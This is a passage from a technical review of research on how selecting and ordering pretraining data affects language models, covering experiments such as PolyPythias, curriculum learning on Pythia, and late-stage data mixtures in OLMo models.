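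A very different search had much the same result. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write and test 1,200 programs for choosing 2.6% of a large, already well-filtered corpus before training. One set of programs was meant to improve a model's prediction of held-out text from the same corpus. On the 125-million-parameter model used for the search, the best program reached 0.9475 bits per byte (lower is better), against 0.9484 for random selection. With 1.3 billion parameters, random selection was slightly better, at 0.7055 against 0.7065. By this measure, a perplexity filter and a quality classifier both did worse than random selection at every model size.

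OPUS provides some contrary evidence. Wang and colleagues also tested a standard target set, apparently a random sample of held-out text, in place of the one that resembled the benchmarks. GPT-2 XL averaged 41.03 with the standard set and 40.29 with random order. Without WSC, the standard set averaged 41.4 and the benchmark-like set 41.0. These differences are small and come from single runs, but they leave open the possibility that avoiding redundant batches helps a little, whatever the target.

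Schoenegger and colleagues' influence score is a version of the negative control, since its target is the training corpus itself, so it should not help much with predicting more text of the same kind. It could still raise BabyLM scores by shifting the mixture of sources toward one that suits the tests, or by changing the batches in a way that compensates for poor tuning.

ACLM also has no outside target, though its query example is something like an internal one. A researcher could use influence to check whether the profile search finds text that helps with the query, by comparing the query's gradient with the gradients of retrieved passages and of random ones. If the retrieved passages align no better with the query than the random ones, the search is not finding helpful text. The check would also reveal garbled queries, because few passages would align with them. It takes a few thousand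 backward passes through a model with about 31 million parameters, and none of the three ACLM papers includes it.

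## Does data order change what the finished model knows?

The order of the training text could affect the sequence in which a model acquires its abilities, how much text it needs to reach a given score, and what it can do after it has gone through all the text.

Suppose two models train on the same passages in different orders. If one learns subject-verb agreement before pronouns and the other the reverse, but both finish at 80% on each, they differ only in route. If one reaches 80% on half as much text and the other later catches up, they also differ in speed. If one finishes at 80% and the other at 70%, they differ in end point. An experiment that stops early can't distinguish a difference in speed from one in end point, and most experiments on order compare scores after a fixed, fairly small amount of training. The ACLM curves for separate grammatical categories are evidence about route,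 but they conflict with the same models' final scores.

### Models trained on shuffled text learn in a similar sequence

Older work suggests that models trained on shuffled text learn in nearly the same order. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) compares models with different starting parameters, architectures and training data. The models acquired grammatical constructions in a similar order, even though their final scores differed. A model's overall score was enough to predict which constructions it could already handle.

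Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, found the same regularity at the level of single words. They trained five GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, each with its own starting parameters and its own shuffle of 5.1 billion tokens of web text. At 222 points during training, they measured each model's surprisal on the same million tokens of unseen text, which gave each token a learning curve in every run. Typically, a token's curve in one run was closer to its curve in another run than 99.93% of the other tokens' curves were.

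The models also passed through the same stages. After about 1,000 steps their predictions resembled plain word frequencies. They then came to resemble predictions from counts of two-, three-, four- and five-token sequences, in that order. The surprisal of some tokens, such as the second half of "fastlane" (a programming tool), fell, rose and fell again at similar points in all five runs. Each run shuffled the data differently, so a passage that one model had just read can't explain a rise that all five share.

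Chang and colleagues argue from these patterns that some capabilities depend on others. That supports part of the idea Hong and colleagues used to explain ACLM, that a good order might follow such dependencies. But models trained on shuffled data already learn capabilities in this sequence, so a data order that matches it would have to get them through it faster or further to help.

Two shuffles of the same huge corpus are statistically almost the same stream of text, with the same mixture of sources in every stretch. The similarity between the runs is therefore not evidence about the effect of sorting the text.

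### What changes with a new shuffle?

To tell whether a sorted order has changed a model, a researcher needs to know how much shuffled runs differ from each other. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) provide the best measurement in *PolyPythias*. They trained Pythia models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, until they had ten runs of each. Every run used the same settings and the same 300-billion-token corpus, the Pile, but a different random seed, which changed both the starting parameters and the shuffle.

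Average scores were very stable across the 50 runs, except for two runs at 410 million parameters. Their loss spiked during training and their accuracy fell sharply. Someone comparing a sorted run with a single shuffled run at that size would have had a one in five chance of picking one of these failed runs as the baseline.

Individual answers were much less stable. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. On two sets of science questions, kappa settled at about 0.5. If the questions have four options and the answers are evenly spread, two models of the same size give the same answer to about 62% of them. Models this small guess on many questions, and guesses often differ, so the disagreement is weaker evidence of different knowledge than it may seem. Still, two runs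 with equal scores can get different questions right.

Runs probably differ most on rarer words. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) reports that frequent tokens and function words such as "the" and "of" converge faster and more reliably across seeds than infrequent tokens and content words. Runs of larger models become more alike again late in training, but runs of smaller models never do.

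The seed in the main runs changed both the starting parameters and the shuffle, so those runs can't isolate the effect of the shuffle. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, has also released 160-million-parameter models that vary only one of the two. Nishida and colleagues used them to check how consistently different topics move a model toward its final parameters. Three runs that differed only in their starting parameters behaved almost identically. Runs that differed only in the shuffle varied slightly more, mostly in one run and only among the passages that contributed least.

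Nishida and colleagues conclude that data order may matter somewhat more than initialization, but their evidence is thin. Runs with different shuffles also gave the researchers different passages to sample at each point, so some of the extra variation could come from the sampling. They also measured movement toward the final parameters rather than what the finished model can do.

Another experiment points slightly the other way. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait, such as a liking for dogs, by training on a teacher model's output that has no visible connection to the trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tests this between Pythia models, measuring how much more likely the student is to show the trait than a control model. For the dog trait, this difference was 38 percentage points smaller when the student and teacher had trained on different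 shuffles than when they were the same model, and 46 points smaller when they had started from different parameters. Averaged over all the traits, the reductions were 32 and 35 points.

Training on the same data shuffled differently produces a model that is quite different inside, even if it starts from the same parameters. The scores in *PolyPythias* suggest that the two models are usually about equally capable.

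### Sorting 300 billion tokens

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Mohamed Elgaar and Hadi Amiri tested training orders that are far from random. They trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, in random order and in three sorted orders. At 1 billion parameters, their budget covered only random order and one sorted order. Every run used the same 2,048-token passages once each, so neither selection nor repetition varied, which makes the study a cleaner test of order than almost any other at this scale.

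They scored each passage in one of three ways and sorted from the lowest score to the highest:

- **Age of acquisition** is the average age at which people learn the passage's words, according to published ratings.
- **Word frequency** is the average frequency of its words in American film subtitles.
- **Verb variation** is the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs. A passage with 16 verbs, 12 of them different, scores 12/4 = 3. If all 16 are "is", it scores 0.25.

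Sorting passages by rising word frequency tends to put the easier ones first, even though passages with rare words also get low scores. Elgaar and Amiri compared the scores with the average loss of trained models and found that passages with higher scores were harder for the models on all three measures, with correlations of 0.76 for verb variation, 0.73 for word frequency and 0.62 for age of acquisition. This is mostly because of computer code and tables, which are easy to predict but contain few dictionary words. The scoring software gives unknown words a score of zero, so these passages come first. The highest-scoring passages include some odd documents, such as a Spanish vocabulary list full of verbs and a page that repeats the letter A.

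Elgaar and Amiri used a method from *PolyPythias* to test whether models trained on sorted data developed differently during training. The method computes statistics of a model's parameters at each snapshot, such as their average size and spread. A hidden Markov model, a statistical tool for finding distinct states in a sequence of measurements, then groups the snapshots into five phases. In the shuffled *PolyPythias* runs, the phases changed at nearly the same time regardless of the seed. For models with 160 million parameters, the changes came at about steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000 out of 143,000, and the spread between runs was at most about 1,600 steps.

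The sorted runs went through the same phases as the random one and differed only in how long they stayed in each. The run sorted by word frequency stayed longer in one of the middle phases, and the other two sorted runs stayed longer in the second-to-last phase.

This is limited evidence of a shared route. Elgaar and Amiri fitted the phases only on the smallest model and used one set of phases for all orders. All the runs followed the same schedule of step sizes. In *PolyPythias*, changes in the models' internal representations roughly tracked that schedule, so the schedule alone might produce similar phases in models that are learning different things. The phases describe the parameters as a whole, so they would probably not show that a model had learned one construction before another.

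### Why did the small models get worse late in training?

Up to 60 billion tokens, the different training orders gave similar results. After that, the loss of the smaller models trained in random order stopped falling and began to rise, while the models trained on sorted data were more stable. Elgaar and Amiri tracked two possible causes.

The gradient noise scale measures how much the gradients of individual examples disagree. It is the total variance of the gradients divided by the squared length of their average. Suppose a model has one parameter, and half the examples have a gradient of 3 and half have a gradient of 5. The average is 4 and the variance is 1, so the noise scale is 1/16, and every example's gradient has the same sign as the average. If the gradients are −4 and 12 instead, the average is still 4 but the variance is 64, so the noise scale is 4, and half the gradients have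 the opposite sign from the average. A batch then needs about four examples before the noise in its average is as small as the average itself.

Random order led to a higher noise scale than the sorted orders in models with 14 to 70 million parameters, particularly late in training. In models with 160 and 410 million parameters, the difference was smaller and less consistent.

Elgaar and Amiri give a mathematical reason why noise might matter. For a bowl-shaped loss and a constant step size η, training does not settle at the best parameters but keeps jittering around them, at a typical squared distance of at most

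(η / μ) σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the gradient and μ measures how steeply the bowl curves. Cutting the variance to a quarter halves the distance. If harder examples have noisier gradients, an order that saves them for last keeps the model steadier for longer.

Elgaar and Amiri offer this bound only as motivation, and it fits language model training loosely. Language models do not have bowl-shaped losses, and developers shrink the step size toward the end of training. The bound also assumes that a batch's gradient equals, on average, the gradient for the whole corpus, which is true for shuffled text but not for sorted text. A stretch of sorted text contains similar passages, which would have similar gradients. If Elgaar and Amiri measured noise on the text each model was training on at the time, the sorted orders would almost automatically show less of it.

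The other possible cause is saturation of the output head, the model's last layer, which turns an internal list of numbers into a score for each of about 50,000 tokens. The list has only 128 numbers in the smallest Pythia model and 1,024 in the 410-million-parameter one, so a small model has to represent its predictions for all the tokens with few numbers. With enough training, it can reach the limit of what those numbers can represent, and a few directions in the layer then come to dominate the others.

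Elgaar and Amiri measure this with "singular entropy". They take the layer's strength in each of its independent directions, convert the strengths to shares that add up to 1, and measure how far the shares are from equal. If a layer has four directions of equal strength, the value is 0. If one direction has 85% of the strength and the other three have 5% each, the value is about 0.8, and the maximum for four directions is 1.39.

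In models with up to 160 million parameters, random order led to sudden rises in this value late in training, at about the time the loss got worse, while the sorted orders did not. At 410 million parameters, the difference was almost gone, and at 1 billion the differences were also small.

The late decline under random order is unlikely to come from one bad run. Van der Wal and colleagues, with ten runs at each size, also saw accuracy drop partway through training at every size except 410 million parameters. They attribute the drop to the same saturation.

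It happens under conditions that developers avoid, though. A common rule for efficient training, from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, gives a 410-million-parameter model about 8 billion tokens. The same rule gives a 14-million-parameter model about 0.3 billion, a thousandth of what it received here. The BabyLM models were trained on far less text. Elgaar and Amiri's 31-million-parameter models received some 2,000 times as much as the best ACLM model, which is about the same size. A sorted order may keep badly overtrained small models from degrading without helping models that train for a normal length of time.

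Elgaar and Amiri trained a 31-million-parameter model on the verb-variation order in reverse, from hardest to easiest. It lost the late accuracy advantage of the original order, but its singular entropy still ended well below that of the random-order model. The reversed model so avoided most of the saturation without keeping the accuracy advantage, which suggests saturation is only part of the explanation. Accuracy here is an average over eight tests, and *PolyPythias* reports that Pythia models of these sizes score no better than guessing on four of them.

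### Gains on some grammar tests and losses on others

Elgaar and Amiri then compared the finished models on the 67 sets of sentence pairs in BLiMP. Most sets showed no clear effect of order, but the researchers picked out five with large differences. The table gives the difference from random order, in percentage points, for seven combinations of test and order.

| Test | Order | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M | Average |
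|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wh-questions (object gap) | Verb variation | +12.2 | +18.7 | +13.6 | +1.2 | −1.5 | +8.8 |
| Causatives | Verb variation | +8.0 | +2.1 | +6.4 | +2.2 | +3.5 | +4.4 |
| Superlative quantifiers | Verb variation | −30.5 | −15.7 | −4.0 | −17.7 | +1.0 | −13.4 |
| Superlative quantifiers | Word frequency | −26.4 | −0.5 | −31.7 | −14.8 | +3.5 | −14.0 |
| Superlative quantifiers | Age of acquisition | −35.6 | +12.0 | −9.9 | −7.7 | −3.9 | −9.0 |
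| Scope of "only" | Word frequency | −2.4 | +12.0 | −34.2 | +17.3 | −14.7 | −4.4 |
| Ellipsis in noun phrases | Word frequency | +0.3 | −2.3 | −4.2 | −5.1 | −5.3 | −3.3 |

The wh-question test has pairs such as "Ann found the cup that Tim might want" and "Ann found what Tim might want the cup", where the second is ungrammatical. The test of superlative quantifiers has pairs such as "No boy ate more than six plums" and "No boy ate at least six plums", where the second is odd.

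Elgaar and Amiri highlight a 9-point gain on wh-questions from ordering data by verb variation and a 14-point loss on superlative quantifiers from ordering it by word frequency. They attribute the gain to early exposure to varied verbs, which they say helps a model learn how verbs combine with their objects. They suggest the loss occurs because starting with code delays the ordinary sentences in which quantifiers appear. But on superlative quantifiers, age of acquisition also lost 9 points, and verb variation lost 13, more than it gained on wh-questions.

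The scores are also noisy. As the models get larger, the gap for the scope of "only" swings from 12 points above random order to 34 below, then to 17 above and 15 below. The order is the same in each of those columns, so much of the swing must be variation between runs. Picking the five most affected tests out of 67 also tends to select those where chance exaggerated the difference. Several of the underlying scores are below 50%, including 26% on superlative quantifiers for the smallest model sorted by age of acquisition. A model that far below chance is systematically scoring the wrong sentence higher, and such a simple bias could easily flip between runs.

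At 410 million parameters, the gaps on wh-questions and superlative quantifiers had shrunk to between −3.9 and +3.5 points, consistent with the general pattern that order matters less as models grow. Ellipsis is an exception. Its gap grew steadily with model size to 5.3 points, one of the few consistent trends in the table. A larger model might close that gap too, but Elgaar and Amiri did not train a 1-billion-parameter model in the word-frequency order, so the comparison can't be made at that size.

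### Is it the order or the source?

Sorting by any of these scores also changes when the model trains on each kind of text. The Pile combines code, scientific papers, patents, web pages and other sources, and scores differ between them. The word-frequency order puts most of the code from GitHub and the programming questions from Stack Exchange early, medical abstracts near the middle, and general web pages late. Random order keeps the mixture nearly constant throughout training.

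The kind of text a model sees last can change its test scores, however difficult that text is, as encyclopedia pages probably did in *Preference Curriculum*. Web pages score high on both word frequency and verb variation, so sorting by either measure puts them late in training. Models trained in either order lost about 14 points on superlative quantifiers. A shared cause, such as the schedule of sources, would explain this more easily than anything specific to verbs.

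Elgaar and Amiri acknowledge that their experiments can't separate difficulty from source. They propose sorting passages only within each source, roughly as Fan and Jaggi did, or matching the mixture of sources at every stage of training. The source schedule is also worth studying on its own, because developers of large models deliberately change the mixture late in training.

### A task in which the order decides everything

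In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) makes the strongest claim that data order affects the finished model. LeDoux argues that the order carries information of its own, and that shuffling turns this information into noise.

Each training step changes the parameters, which changes the gradient of the next batch, so the result of training on two batches depends on their order. Suppose a model has one parameter, currently at 5. Batch A pulls it toward 0 and batch B toward 10, and each step covers a tenth of the distance. Training on A and then B moves the parameter to 4.5 and then to 5.05. Training on B and then A moves it to 5.5 and then to 4.95. The difference of 0.1 comes from the order alone. It shrinks with the square of the step size, so halving the step size cuts it to a quarter. When the data is reshuffled every epoch, such differences point in random directions and mostly cancel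 out. LeDoux's idea is that repeating the same order every epoch lets them add up.

LeDoux tested this with a small transformer that learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 9,973. The model trained on 300,000 pairs, about 0.3% of all possible pairs. Four runs used the same pairs and starting parameters.

| Order of the pairs | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Epochs of training |
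|---|---|---|
| Sorted in strides of 99, repeated every epoch | 99.5% | 487 |
| One random shuffle, repeated every epoch | 99.5% | 659 |
| A new random shuffle every epoch | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by the correct answer | 0.01% | 5,000 |

For this task, data order clearly affected the finished model as well as how it learned. Networks solve this kind of task by representing numbers as waves, and the dominant wave in the model trained in strides of 99 had a frequency of 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99 and rounded. LeDoux tried six random seeds and found the same frequency each time, although one of the six models stalled at an accuracy of 20 to 25%.

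These results are limited evidence about language models. LeDoux ran the new-shuffle baseline with only one seed. Repeating an order also keeps the same 256 pairs together in each batch, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the sequence from the effect of the grouping. LeDoux concedes that the task is unusually favourable, because almost any fixed order of numbers contains some periodic pattern that a wave-based solution can use. A fixed order of sentences may not contain such a pattern, and the experiments include no language model.

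LeDoux also reports that the order accounts for about 85% of the size of the gradient over an epoch. But this share was between 83% and 89% in all four runs, including the two that failed to learn the task. The share includes every random fluctuation that depends on the order, so it is a poor measure of whether the order helps.

The advantage also shrinks when there is more data. In a smaller version of the task, with a divisor of 97 and about a quarter of the pairs available for training, every non-adversarial order reached the target accuracy, but at different speeds. With strong weight decay, which discourages large parameters, the repeated shuffle took an average of 230 epochs over five runs and fresh shuffles took 253. With weak weight decay, the averages were 1,206 and 1,776. A large language model usually reads most of its text only once, so it has no repeated order that could build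 up such an effect.

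## Why do large training runs save some data for last?

Developers of large models shuffle most of their pretraining text but deliberately change the mixture near the end. They raise the share of the sources they value most, such as mathematics, code and carefully filtered web pages, while lowering the step size to zero. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, the mixture changed only as a side effect of sorting. Developers call this final stage mid-training or annealing. *Zamba* (2024) credits the 2024 model MiniCPM with the first detailed public account of it, though earlier developers may have done the same without disclosing it.

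### What comes last

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data and code, so its OLMo models are among the best documented. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters that trained on 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of them from web pages, and then on 50 billion tokens of a new mixture, about 1% more text. The mixture draws on highly rated web pages, academic papers, Wikipedia, question-and-answer forums, instructions with answers, and 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics, mostly written by other language models. The team ran this last stage three times with different shuffles and averaged the resulting models' parameters. The larger models got three runs of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion.

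The 7-billion-parameter model's average test score rose from 53.0 to 62.9, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 24.1% to 67.5%. The 32-billion-parameter model's average rose from 66.3 to 73.3.

Olmo 3, the next generation, was trained in three stages (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The first was pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The second used 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, questions and answers, instructions and written-out reasoning, mixed with good web pages. The third used 50 or 100 billion tokens, including long scientific documents that taught the model to handle 65,536 tokens at once instead of 8,192. Those documents came last because training on long sequences takes much more computation.

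The last stage of training can range from tens of millions of tokens to more than a trillion. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes changing the data mixture for the final 40 million tokens. The final phase in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) includes about a trillion tokens of code and 330 billion of mathematics.

Saving data for last also lets developers test it with less compute. A developer can't repeat a 4-trillion-token run for every candidate source, but can restart from a saved snapshot and train briefly on each one. Walsh and colleagues ran 19 such trials on 130 billion tokens in total. In one, training on 576 million tokens, about a third of them mathematics, raised accuracy on 200 GSM8K questions from 28.5% to 63.5%.

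### How much of the gain comes from the data?

Lowering the step size improves a model even if the text stays the same. Walsh and colleagues measured this by continuing training from one snapshot for 50 billion tokens with different data mixtures.

| Last 50 billion tokens | Multiple-choice tests | Written-answer tests | GSM8K sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the snapshot itself) | 69.6 | 63.2 | 28.5 |
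| Unchanged pretraining mixture | 74.0 | 64.5 | 27.0 |
| Better web pages and reference text | 75.2 | 63.8 | 28.5 |
| Better web pages plus mathematics | 75.7 | 69.7 | 52.0 |
| Better web pages plus mathematics and instructions | 75.7 | 70.2 | 46.5 |

On the multiple-choice tests, 4.4 of the 6.1 points gained came from continuing to train on the old mixture while lowering the step size. The new data added at most 1.7. On mathematics, more training on the old mixture didn't help, and the new data added about 20 points or more. Each GSM8K score is based on only 200 questions and has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the gap between the last two rows may be noise.

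The table can't show whether the mathematics helped because it came late, since the new mixtures also changed how much of each source the model trained on. A collection of mathematical web pages went from 0.3% of the text to about 5%, and some sources had not appeared in pretraining. The team did not train a model with the same mathematics spread over all 4 trillion tokens. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, has the same limitation. It describes consistent gains from raising the share of chosen domains in the last 10% of training, but the comparison run kept the old mixture and so included less text from those domains. *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025) describes a recipe that moves the best data late and also repeats it more often.

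Developers also judge the late mixture by particular benchmarks, much as online selection uses a target set. Some of OLMo 2's synthetic mathematics data consists of GSM8K training questions with the numbers changed. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines "high-quality" data as data that improves the target objective from the model's current state.

The best late mixture depends on which skills it is meant to improve. When Ettinger and colleagues left mathematics, code and reasoning data out of the late mixture, the mathematics score was 27.5, compared with 57.3 for the mixture they adopted. Leaving out the question-answering and instruction data instead raised the mathematics score to 60.8 but lowered multiple-choice accuracy outside science from 77.4 to 69.6.

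Late data can also inflate benchmark scores. Earlier research had found that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, so for the last two stages, Ettinger and colleagues removed text that matched their benchmarks. The instruction data they had planned to use contained complete validation sets. Removing the matches substantially lowered scores on some tests, including two of reading comprehension, and made no difference on others.

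### Why late text counts for more

Each training step changes the same parameters, so later steps partly overwrite what earlier ones did. Much of this comes from AdamW, the optimisation algorithm that most developers use. At every step it shrinks all the parameters slightly, which is called weight decay, and then adds an update based on the current batch. The final parameters are therefore a weighted average of all the updates. If η is the step size, λ the strength of the weight decay and T the last step, the weight of the update at step i is

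η(i)λ × (1 − η(i+1)λ) × … × (1 − η(T)λ).

An update's weight is its size when it was made, multiplied by the shrinkage at each later step. Suppose a run has 100 steps and ηλ, the learning rate times the weight decay, falls linearly from 0.1 to zero. An update from the first step has a weight of about 0.06%, because later shrinkage has almost erased it. An update from the last step has a weight of at most 0.1%, because the step size was nearly zero by then. Updates made about 30 steps before the end have the most weight, about 1.9% each.

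A falling step size protects recent learning because the small steps at the end can't undo it, but text seen during those steps has little effect on the model. The model can also forget in a second way. An update that helped given the other parameters at the time may stop helping as those parameters change, even if the update itself has not shrunk.

### Moving the same text to different points

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, trained models on the same data in different orders to measure the effect of position. Each model had 610 million parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens without repetition, with 45 billion from a general mixture and 5 billion from a mixture with 30% GitHub code. In ten runs they put the code-heavy text in a different tenth of training each time, and in another they spread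 it evenly. They did this for three step-size schedules and measured each model's loss on unseen code-heavy text.

All 30 models trained with a block of code-heavy text beat a model trained without any. But for each schedule, only the best of the ten block positions beat shuffling that text evenly through training, and the other positions did worse.

The best position for the data depended on the step-size schedule. It was the final tenth of training when the step size declined steadily to zero, but before the drop when the step size fell suddenly to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. In the second case, a developer watching the ordinary loss curve would probably have chosen wrongly, because the loss fell fastest just after the drop.

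Bergsma and colleagues used a model trained on shuffled text to find the best position for code-heavy text. They measured the finished model's loss on its training batches, in the order it had seen them. The loss on early batches was about as high as on unseen text, and it dipped for batches from later in the run. Shuffled batches are alike on average, so the difference means the model retained some batches better than others. For all three schedules, the tenth of the run with the lowest loss was also the best place for the code-heavy text. Models that saw code there did worst on general text, so it was also the worst place to leave out general text.

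This is a true order effect, because every run used the same text the same number of times. But it was shown only for a block of 5 billion tokens, with the source and position chosen by people, and measured only by loss on similar text. The model's loss showed when to insert the text, but no program used it to select passages or rank them by difficulty. Each position was tested in only one run, but the results were consistent across three schedules, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

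However, when Pythia's developers tested memory by word-for-word recitation, they found that the passages their models could recite came almost evenly from all of training. Bergsma and colleagues reply that recitation may be too coarse a measure to detect smaller differences in retention.

Their formula for predicting the dip combines the weights above with a correction for how far along training is. They fitted the correction on models with 111 million parameters, and the predicted curves correlated at about 0.98 with measured ones for models up to 3.3 billion. They use the formula to explain why Llama 3's largest model gained nothing on GSM8K from a final phase on GSM8K's training questions, while the 8-billion-parameter model gained a lot. The large model's last 40 million tokens made up only about three steps, when the step size was already close to zero. This explanation is plausible,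 but they did not retrain the model to check it, and a model that large may have had less to gain.

They also continued training a 3.9-billion-parameter model for 18 billion tokens, with a block of 1.3 billion tokens rich in mathematics. Putting the block halfway through gave a slightly lower loss on mathematical text than putting it at the end, at all three peak step sizes they tried.

### Late data is quick to learn and quick to lose

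A developer who will train the model further has a reason to include some specialised data in pretraining instead of saving it all for last. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) splits a fixed amount of specialised data between pretraining and a dedicated last stage. Saving all of it for the last stage gave the lowest loss on that data immediately afterwards. But after later fine-tuning on other data, models that had trained on some of the specialised data during pretraining retained it best.

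*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that mixing some of the specialised data into pretraining beats reserving it all for fine-tuning. For a music collection, the best share of the pretraining mix was 10% in runs shorter than about 30 billion tokens and 2 to 5% at 200 billion. In longer runs, a high share repeats the small collection so often that the model overfits.

Training on one kind of text for a long time can also make a model slower to learn another. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters ended with a higher loss on English if they had first trained on code, mathematics or other languages. The effect also appeared in the usual order, with English first and the specialised text second.

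One direct comparison without these complications favours late placement over even mixing. *Valley2* (2025) compared the two while fine-tuning a model that handles images and text, and putting the better half of the data last gave better results on every measure. But fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so this is weak evidence about a run of trillions of tokens.

### Saving the best documents instead of the best sources

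Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to individual documents in *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training*. They used FineWeb-Edu's ratings of educational value to arrange the same billion tokens in different orders, trained a 160-million-parameter model on each order, and averaged each model's scores on eight tests.

| Order of the documents | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
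| Random | 37.09 |
| Highest-rated tenth first | 37.10 |
| Lowest-rated tenth last | 36.93 |
| Highest-rated tenth last | 37.53 |
| Lowest-rated tenth first, highest-rated tenth last | 38.28 |
| Fully sorted from low to high | 37.61 |

Models did better when the best-rated pages came last, but not when they came first. The gaps are small, and the models score close to chance on four of the tests. The larger runs are more convincing. Dai and colleagues trained models of four sizes, up to 1.7 billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens from each of two corpora. They tested two orders in which ratings mostly rise but training returns to lower-rated pages at intervals. Both orders beat random order in all eight settings, by 0.4 to 3.5 points.

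The same experiments show forgetting directly. In a fully sorted run, perplexity on the lowest-rated tenth of pages fell quickly while the model trained on similar pages, then rose in the second half, when the model saw only higher-rated ones. Going through the whole range of ratings three times prevented the rise.

Dai and colleagues order individual documents by a quality rating that is fixed before training and doesn't depend on what the model finds hard. Highly rated pages probably resemble the science and reasoning questions in the tests more than other web pages do, so the recency effect would predict the gain.
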